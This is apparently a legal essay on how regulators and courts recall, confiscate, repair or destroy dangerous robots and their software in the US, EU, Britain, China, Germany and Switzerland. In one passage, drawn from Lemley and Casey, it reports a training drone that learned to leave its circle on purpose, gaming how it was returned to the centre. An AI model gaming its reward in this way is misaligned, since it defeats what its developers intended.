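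The FDA orders the recall of a medical device in two steps. If it finds a reasonable probability of death or serious harm, it orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. It must offer the company a hearing before it can expand this into a recall order. That order cannot cover devices held by individual patients, or those in hospitals if removing them would endanger health more than leaving them in use. These limits make sense for a device that a patient depends on, and they could matter for a care robot that helps somebody get out of bed. A company that begins a correction or removal on its own initiative to reduce a health risk must generally report it to the FDA within ten working days.

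### The gap for robots sold to businesses

The CPSC covers only products that companies customarily make or sell for consumers to use. A robot made for factories falls outside that definition, and it usually isn't a motor vehicle or medical device either. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplaces through its powers over employers. It can fine a warehouse for letting workers stand near a dangerous robot, but it cannot make the manufacturer fix the same model in 200 other warehouses.

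If an OSHA inspector finds an imminent danger and the employer won't remove it, the agency can ask a federal court to stop the work. Some state agencies can act faster. In California, an inspector can prohibit the use of a dangerous machine by putting a notice on it. Both powers apply to one workplace at a time.

There are a few exceptions. The FDA regulates radiation from electronic products, including lasers, so it could require a correction if a warehouse robot's laser scanner endangered people's eyes. The CPSC could also act if the company customarily sold the same humanoid to households, even if every injury so far had happened at work.

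A manufacturer of purely industrial robots still has reasons to correct a fault. Injured workers may sue it, many states recognise a duty to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale, and contracts with large customers may require repairs. But no federal agency would check how many robots the manufacturer had corrected. Giving OSHA or the CPSC power to order recalls of workplace robots would close this gap, and the CPSC seems the more practical choice because it already deals with manufacturers.

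### The European Union

European law has no comparable gap, because it regulates machinery whether the buyer is a household or a business. Three sets of rules matter most for ground robots. Driverless cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, which let both national authorities and the European Commission order recalls.

Once the Machinery Regulation applies in January 2027, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine presents a risk, the manufacturer must also immediately tell the authorities in the countries where it supplied the machine. Importers have similar duties, and distributors must make sure that somebody takes the necessary action. A robot sold only for domestic use may count as a household appliance and fall under electrical and radio rules instead, but those impose much the same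 duties.

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives consumers extra protection. Manufacturers must use an EU website to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health, without undue delay. In a recall, the company must contact every affected consumer it can identify. It must normally offer a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund, and it must collect any product that the consumer can't easily carry, such as a 35 kg humanoid.

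EU law uses "recall" for measures to get a product back from its users. A company that repairs every robot through an update has taken a corrective measure but may not have carried out a recall under EU law. American regulators would probably call the same update a recall, so EU and US recall figures are hard to compare.

The Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 lets national authorities act if companies don't. An authority first tells the company to correct the problem. It can require a withdrawal, meaning unsold machines come off the market, or a recall of those already sold. It can also require the company to destroy the product or make it inoperable. Each measure must be proportionate. If a product poses a serious risk and there is no other effective way to eliminate it, the authority must make sure the product is withdrawn or recalled. The authority normally gives the company at least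 ten working days to respond before deciding, but can skip this in an emergency.

These orders apply to manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar businesses. They don't apply to a hotel that only uses a cleaning robot, although the hotel could take on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modified the machine. So in practice, a destruction order mostly covers stock and returned machines.

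### What the AI Act adds for now

Few of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems help with a dangerous robot yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation instead. The Act's serious-incident procedure gives providers no more than 15 days to report most incidents, but this procedure doesn't currently require a robot manufacturer to report an arm that hits people.

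The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. They cover, for example, AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Most transparency duties have applied since August 2026, so a robot that talks to people must generally make clear that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the rules in force. This power could help with a companion robot that manipulated children, but it is poorly suited to one with a faulty arm.

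The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that many products build on. Their providers have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026. If necessary, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If several companies' robots ran on the same model and it gave all of them dangerous instructions, acting against the model might be quicker than acting against each robot separately. But the Commission would have to show that the problem lay in the model and not in how each company had used it.

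### A humanoid's arm after a bad update

Suppose a company sends an update to its humanoid robots on Monday 1 March 2027. On Tuesday, one of them swings its arm and breaks the wrist of a person handing it a cup. On Wednesday, a second robot injures someone, and staff realise that both robots had just installed the update. The robots aren't medical devices.

| | Sold to homes in the US | Sold only to US warehouses | Sold in the EU |
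|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturer; importer, distributor or retailer that knows of the danger | Employer | Manufacturer; importer or distributor that knows of the danger |
| To whom | CPSC | OSHA or the state's equivalent | Market surveillance authorities |
| By when | Thursday 4 March | 24 hours after learning of a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye; 8 hours after learning of a death | Immediately |
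| Who can order a recall | CPSC, after offering a hearing; a federal court, if the danger is imminent | Nobody, in most cases | Market surveillance authority |

The manufacturer should withdraw the update before doing any of this paperwork, and tell users to switch their robots off until it has.

In the American home, a company that needed the full ten working days to investigate would have until 18 March to report, but two similar injuries straight after an update would make that delay hard to justify. Under the CPSC's Fast Track programme, a company that reports on 4 March and is ready to start its recall within 20 working days, by 1 April, can avoid a formal finding that its product is hazardous. If it restores the old software without reporting, it has probably broken the reporting rule, even if nobody else gets hurt.

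If the worker with a broken wrist in the American warehouse goes home from the emergency room without being admitted, the employer has seven days to record the injury in its own log but doesn't have to call OSHA. The manufacturer doesn't have to report to OSHA either. A second warehouse could be using the same update that day, and its operator might hear nothing unless the manufacturer chose to warn it.

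The EU requires manufacturers to report "immediately" but sets no number of hours, so its deadline is more open to argument than the American one. The manufacturer must report the accident whether the robot hit a householder or a warehouse worker. The worker's employer may also have to report it under national law. In Germany, for example, an employer must tell the accident insurer within three days if the worker will be unable to work for more than three days.

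If a hacker had tampered with the update, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would add further deadlines. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to send an early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident, and 72 hours to give more detail. Both reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the company would have to make sure that product safety officials were also told.

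### Britain and China

In Great Britain, a company that learns that its consumer product is dangerous must tell the authorities, and local trading standards officers or the national Office for Product Safety and Standards can order a recall if other measures won't be enough. The company can usually ask for an independent opinion first, unless the danger is urgent. Britain doesn't have America's gap for workplace robots, because its Health and Safety Executive enforces the machinery supply rules and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts duties directly on the manufacturers of equipment for use at work. The Executive can therefore deal with both the employer and the robot's manufacturer.

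In China, a company has two working days to tell the provincial market regulator about a consumer product that has caused, or may cause, death or serious injury. It must also report a recall abroad within two working days, so Chinese regulators should quickly learn of an American recall of a Chinese humanoid. They can order a recall if the company won't carry one out. For cars, China also treats an update that corrects a safety defect as a recall, which stops manufacturers from fixing such defects quietly.

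### Owners can usually keep a recalled machine

A recall puts duties on the company and very rarely on the machine's owner. American drivers can generally keep using a car with an unrepaired recall. The main federal exception is for rental companies with fleets of 35 or more, which can't rent out recalled cars until they have repaired them. The law covers vehicles rented "without a driver", a phrase that also describes robotaxis quite well, although Congress was thinking of customers who drive themselves.

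Owners of recalled consumer products can also keep them, although American law forbids anyone to resell them. Many people ignore recall notices or never see them. At a workshop in 2017, CPSC staff estimated that companies corrected only about 6% of recalled products that had already reached consumers. A robot manufacturer should be able to correct a much larger share if it can reach the machines over the internet, but someone who buys a used robot and keeps it offline may never hear about the recall.

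The company can encourage owners to give up the robot by offering a full refund or, where its contract allows, remotely limiting what the robot can do. In 2016 Samsung sent updates that stopped its recalled Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging, because some owners had kept them despite the risk of fire. Disabling a care robot could be more dangerous than disabling a phone, because someone may depend on the robot.

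If an owner refuses every offer and keeps using a dangerous robot, the authorities have to deal with that machine individually. A recall notice would help them show that the owner knew about the danger, but police would still need their ordinary powers to take the robot away.

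## Court orders to forfeit, return or destroy a robot

Police can't keep a robot permanently just because it once hurt someone. They can return it as it is, return it after a repair, sell it once a court has ended the owner's title, or destroy it. In the United States, forfeiture depends on a crime, so courts have no obvious power to take a robot from its owner only because its software is dangerous. German police law provides such a power. American states could create one by modelling robot hearings on their dangerous-dog hearings, but unlike a dog, a robot may have the same fault as thousands of others.

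| Ending | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Owner asks the police, then a court | Police must return it once the reason for taking it has gone |
| Return after repair | Usually by agreement | A criminal court can order changes instead of confiscation |
| Forfeiture and sale | Government must link the robot to a crime that a forfeiture statute covers | Criminal court, after an unlawful act; police, in limited cases |
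| Destruction | Government, after forfeiture; otherwise a specific statute or the owner's consent | Court or police, for example if a sale would bring the danger back |

In federal cases, an owner can ask a judge to return seized property under Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The judge may set conditions that keep the property available as evidence, but the rule doesn't mention conditions to make it safe. Prosecutors and the owner can agree that a technician will replace the brakes or reinstall older software before the owner gets the robot back. The agreement should name somebody independent to test the repair, because the owner's technician has an interest in passing it.

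### Forfeiture in the United States

A crime triggers every forfeiture, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2023). Criminal forfeiture requires the owner's conviction and takes only the defendant's share of the property. Civil forfeiture is a case against the property itself, which the law treats as the offender. A federal case over a humanoid might be called *United States v. One Unitree G1*. Naming the robot as the defendant is only a way to settle everyone's claims to it in a single case.

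If a customer uses a rented robot to deliver drugs, the government can probably seek forfeiture of the robot. If the robot breaks someone's leg because of a bad software update, there may be no crime, and so no basis for forfeiture. A hacker convicted under federal computer-crime law can lose equipment used in the attack, but not a hijacked robot that belongs to someone else.

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets the federal timetable. Suppose federal agents seize a robot on 1 March 2027. They normally have 60 days, until 30 April, to notify the owner. If they post the letter that day, the owner has until at least 4 June to file a sworn claim. If the owner files on 4 June, the government has 90 days, until 2 September, to start a court case or return the robot. Six months can pass before a judge sees the file, although owners can ask for earlier release in some hardship cases.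 The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the Constitution does not entitle owners to a separate early hearing on whether police may keep the property in the meantime.

At trial, the government must show that the robot is more likely than not subject to forfeiture. If it claims that somebody used the robot in a crime, it must also prove a substantial connection between the robot and the crime. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the owner keeps title until the government wins a judgment and can raise any available defence before then.

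A robot company's most important defence is that it is an innocent owner. It must prove that it didn't know about the crime, or that it did everything reasonable to stop the crime once it found out. Warning the police and withdrawing the customer's permission would help. A company that could have halted the robot remotely but let the rental continue would have trouble with this defence. Lenders with a recorded security interest and companies leasing the robot also count as owners, so a bank that financed a fleet can object to the forfeiture.

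Owners have not always had this protection. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a leased yacht on which police had found marijuana, although the leasing company knew nothing about it. Congress created the present federal defence in 2000. An owner in a state case may have less protection, because the Court held in 1996 that the Constitution doesn't require such a defence.

The Institute for Justice's *The Federal Government* gives federal forfeiture law a D-minus, partly because owners must prove their innocence and all the proceeds go to law enforcement. The Institute campaigns against civil forfeiture, but both points are real weaknesses. The U.S. Senate bill *S. 263* (2025) would instead make the government prove that an owner was not innocent. That would help robot owners, because it is hard to prove that nobody in a large company knew what one customer was doing.

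The penalty must also be in proportion to the offence. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to the states. The case concerned the forfeiture of a Land Rover worth more than four times the maximum fine for its owner's offence. A state's attempt to forfeit a $12,000 humanoid over a minor prank might fail under the same ban.

### Confiscation in Germany

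German criminal courts may confiscate an object used to commit an intentional offence, normally only if the offender owns it. The robot that police took in Cologne could be confiscated under this rule if a court convicted its owner, but the judge would have to weigh the robot's value against the offence. In a decision published in the law journal HRRS, the Federal Court of Justice said that optional confiscation must not be out of proportion to the crime or to the blame of the person who would lose the object.

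Under section 74b of the German Criminal Code, in the English translation published by juris, a court may confiscate an object that endangers the public or that somebody is likely to use for further unlawful acts, even if the offender was not to blame or the object belongs to someone else. An uninvolved owner receives its market value in compensation, unless the owner was at least reckless about its use in the crime. A hotel whose cleaning robot was confiscated after a guest hijacked it would therefore normally receive compensation. An American owner in the same position would have to rely on the innocent-owner defence and, if it succeeded, would get the robot back instead of money.

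The object must be connected with the offence. In *4 StR 366/20* (2021), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned an order that reserved the right to confiscate a BMW from its owner, because the lower court had not found that the defendant, who did not own the car, had used it to commit an intentional offence. The judges rejected a wider reading that would have covered any dangerous object investigators came across. If police investigating one robot found five more with the same fault in a garage, a criminal court could not confiscate those five under section 74b.

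Under Section 74f, if a milder measure than confiscating a dangerous object would work, the court must reserve the confiscation and order that measure instead, such as removing a part or altering the object. If the owner complies, the court lifts the reservation and can return the object. For a robot, the court could order the owner to remove a home-made arm attachment or install software that limits its speed. Under a similar Austrian rule, set out in JUSLINE's *§ 26 StGB Einziehung*, owners can avoid confiscation by removing the dangerous feature, and a court can confiscate an uninvolved person's property only if that person can't offer assurance against further criminal use.

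If a robot is dangerous but nobody has committed an offence, police law still applies. In Bavaria, the BayPAG provision *Verwertung und Vernichtung sichergestellter Sachen* lets police sell a seized object if, after a year, returning it would still recreate the reason for seizing it. They can also sell it if storage costs too much, which guidance published by Gesetze Bayern explains as more than the object is worth. The owner can prevent a sale on that ground by paying for the storage. German police laws generally allow police to destroy an object if selling it would leave the danger in place, as with a robot whose brakes nobody can repair. The owner can challenge the decision in an administrative court.

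### From deodands to dog hearings

English law once took objects from their owners for causing harm, even if nobody had committed a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015) explains that an ox, knife or cart that killed a person became a "deodand", which the Crown confiscated. The proceeds were supposed to go to religious or charitable uses. In practice, owners usually kept the object and paid a value set by the coroner's jury.

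Railways made deodands expensive. After a crash near Reading killed a group of workmen in 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its trucks. The money would not have gone to the men's families. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and, in a separate act, gave the families of people killed through someone's fault a right to sue. This was a clear improvement, because whoever was at fault now had to compensate the family. But an owner can pay damages and keep using the dangerous thing, so legislators still needed a way to deal with animals that were likely to attack again.

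California's dangerous-dog law shows how such a procedure works. Police or animal-control officers ask for a hearing, which normally takes place between five and ten working days after the owner receives notice. The officers can hold the dog until then if it is an immediate threat. They must show, using incident reports and witnesses, that the dog is more likely than not dangerous. The owner can reply and has five days to appeal. A dog that has severely injured someone without provocation counts as "vicious", but officers may destroy it only if releasing it would significantly threaten public safety. Otherwise the owner gets it back with conditions.

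English courts can also make a destruction order that takes effect only if the owner fails to keep the dog under proper control. They consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the owner is a fit person to keep it.

A state could adapt most of this for robots. The city would file the request, the robot would stay switched off, and both its owner and its manufacturer would get notice. An engineer's test would replace the assessment of temperament. Ten working days is probably too short to test complex software, so the court could decide quickly whether to keep the robot in custody and wait for the results before deciding whether to order its destruction. Courts should order destruction less often than they do for dogs, because a technician can replace a faulty sensor.

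Courts also need to treat a robot's past behaviour differently from a dog's. One dog's bite is weak evidence about another dog, but if 40 robots run the same software, an incident involving any of them is evidence about all 40.

### Lemley and Casey's "robot death penalty"

*Remedies for Robots*, by the Stanford legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2019), makes the fullest argument for court-ordered shutdowns. They begin with a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, somebody switched it off and carried it back inside. This in effect rewarded the behaviour the engineers wanted to prevent, and the software learned that, near the edge, flying out was the quickest way to the middle.

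The drone shows why ordinary legal remedies work badly on machines. A court order deters people because they understand it and fear the consequences, but a penalty affects a robot's behaviour only if somebody has built it into the software. A judge can order the company to change the software, but the order must be more specific than "don't hit children". Lemley and Casey suggest something like an order to stop the car when the chance of a pedestrian entering the junction exceeds 0.2%. Few judges could choose that number sensibly, and rushed changes to the software may introduce new faults.

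If a robot keeps causing unjustified harm and nobody can correct it, a court can order it shut down, a remedy Lemley and Casey call the robot death penalty. The remedy is crude, but it works even if nobody understands the software, and it lets engineers test the machine without endangering the public. Courts demand extraordinary proof before executing a person because people have a right to life, whereas a robot's owner stands to lose only property, and the shutdown can be reversed if somebody has kept a copy of the code.

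Even so, Lemley and Casey think courts should rarely order it. Software that has learned something dangerous may also have learned something valuable, and deletion destroys both. They want strong evidence that the robot does more harm than good and that nothing less intrusive would work. This seems a better test than another idea they mention in passing, shutting down the worst 10% of robots in each category every year, because that rule would still remove a tenth of them even if every model became very safe.

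Their proposal is hardest to apply to owners who aren't part of the case. A court that rules against a manufacturer can stop it from selling more robots, but it generally can't take robots from customers who have had no chance to object. Software updates make this less clear. Lemley and Casey cite a 2006 patent case in which a court ordered EchoStar, a satellite television company, to disable recording functions in boxes customers already had. They accept orders to send out changes, particularly changes that customers can refuse, but think an "upgrade" meant to make a product useless goes too far.

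That limit is sensible for a patent dispute but too strict when a robot may crush someone. A court could order a temporary shutdown immediately, have the company notify every owner through the robot's app, and hear objections before making the shutdown permanent. The manufacturer should refund owners who did nothing wrong.

### Shutting down a robot out of anger

A court may also order a robot's destruction because people are angry with it. Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge Against Robots*, argued that the law should allow punishing robots if doing so gave injured people the right kind of psychological benefit. Lemley and Casey don't deny that the benefit may be real, but compare such punishment to kicking a puppy that can't understand why it is being kicked. They worry that juries will want to punish robots, so they suggest limiting juries' role in choosing the remedy.

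Lemley and Casey have the better argument, mainly because revenge would punish the wrong party. Smashing the robot costs its owner money even if the manufacturer caused the fault, and it may leave the public believing that the problem is solved. But the injured person's wish to be heard is reasonable. A hearing could let that person describe what happened, while a judge who has the test results chooses between repair and destruction.

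Other writers take the punishment of robots more seriously. Scholten's *The Robo-Criminal* (2019) examines when a robot could be criminally liable and how a court might punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers military robots that might be morally responsible, though it acknowledges that most theorists find the idea ludicrous. The law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch concluded in 2019 that punishing AI could be justified in theory, but that modest changes to the criminal law for people would be a better solution. These arguments give a court little reason to punish a delivery robot that can't understand what it did. A robot that could understand would presumably also have a claim to a defence. Lemley and Casey think the law might one day give some robots a right not to be shut down without a fair procedure.

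### The Random Darknet Shopper

Swiss prosecutors faced a small version of these choices in 2015. The art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik had written a program, the Random Darknet Shopper, that spent up to $100 in bitcoin a week on random purchases from an illegal online market. A gallery in St. Gallen displayed what arrived, including ten ecstasy tablets and a scan of a Hungarian passport. The robot was only software on a laptop, but it bought items that its makers had not individually chosen.

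On 12 January, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor seized the whole work. The stated purpose was to destroy the drugs so that they could not endanger other people, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015). Gorton (2015) reported in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* that three months later the artists got everything back except the ecstasy, which the authorities had tested and destroyed. The returned items included the laptop with the program, according to Naked Security.

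According to the artists' account in Vice, the prosecutor dropped the case because possessing the drugs had been a reasonable way to start a public debate. Geere, in *Robot seized and released after buying ecstasy online*, quotes a police spokesperson who gave CNBC a more practical explanation, that the tablets had been safe in the exhibition and the artists never meant to sell or take them. Lemley and Casey write that the robot was subject to criminal penalties, but nobody was punished and the program was not destroyed.

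Swiss law would have allowed the authorities to go further than destroying the tablets. Thommen's *Art. 69 Sicherungseinziehung* explains that Article 69 of the Criminal Code requires courts to confiscate objects that are connected with an offence and endanger people's safety, morality or public order, whether or not anyone can be punished. The court may then have them destroyed. Destroying only the tablets dealt with the immediate danger but left the program unchanged, and it made more purchases for a London exhibition that winter. That was tolerable for a closely supervised art project, but a court should not return a robot whose dangerous software is unchanged unless somebody has found another way to control it.

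### One body, thousands of copies

Scrapping a robot solves the problem if the fault is in that machine, such as a cracked axle, but not if other robots run the same faulty software. Lemley and Casey therefore say that shutting down a robot requires destroying all copies of its code. A fault is even harder to fix in a fleet that learns from shared data, because it may have spread from one machine's experience to the rest. The whole fleet might have to stop unless engineers can isolate the bad data.

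An engineer can often tell whether the fault is in a robot's software or its body by loading the same software into a working robot in a closed test area. If the second robot makes the same mistake, replacing the first one's body will not help. If it doesn't, the engineer should check the first robot's original parts before blaming the software.

The closest American precedent for deleting the software is a series of orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures, after the FTC alleged that it had misled users about the technology. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

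Both cases concerned how the companies got their data. A dangerous robot's training data may be lawful, so these orders are a precedent for the remedy but not for imposing it because a robot is dangerous. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a closer precedent. The agency alleged that the company's facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that staff followed, searched or accused some of them. Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for surveillance for five years, to delete the images and the models based on them, and to tell outside companies to delete their copies.

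The FTC could perhaps use the same power against a robot company, since it can act against business practices that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. But these companies agreed to their orders, and a manufacturer that fought one might argue that other regulators are responsible for physical safety. A product regulator that orders a company to destroy faulty robots should therefore state whether the order covers the software, backups and copies on the company's servers.

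### Copy the evidence first

Nobody should delete a robot's software or scrap its hardware until an independent expert has copied the software and preserved the relevant parts. Lemley and Casey mention a 2017 lawsuit alleging that a robot left its work area in a Michigan car-parts factory and killed a woman. In a case like that, the family needs the evidence to prove a claim, the manufacturer may need it to show that someone else was at fault, and other factories need it to find out whether their own robots are safe.

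The expert should copy the software version, its settings, the sensor records and any commands from a remote server. If the robot learns, the copy must include what the robot had learned by the time of the accident, because the version the company shipped may behave differently. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, lets others check that nobody has changed the copy. A worn gear or damaged sensor can't be copied, so the court should keep the part itself.

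An owner who faces charges should ask the court early for an order to preserve the robot. Such an order protects the owner much better than challenging the robot's destruction afterward. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that police who lose or destroy potentially useful evidence violate a defendant's right to due process only if they acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove.

The preserved copy should stay offline with the court or an independent laboratory. If the company kept it on an ordinary server, an engineer could put it back into service by mistake. FTC deletion orders commonly let companies keep material that a court or another law requires them to retain. An order against a robot's software should make the same exception and set a date for a judge to decide whether anyone still needs the copy.
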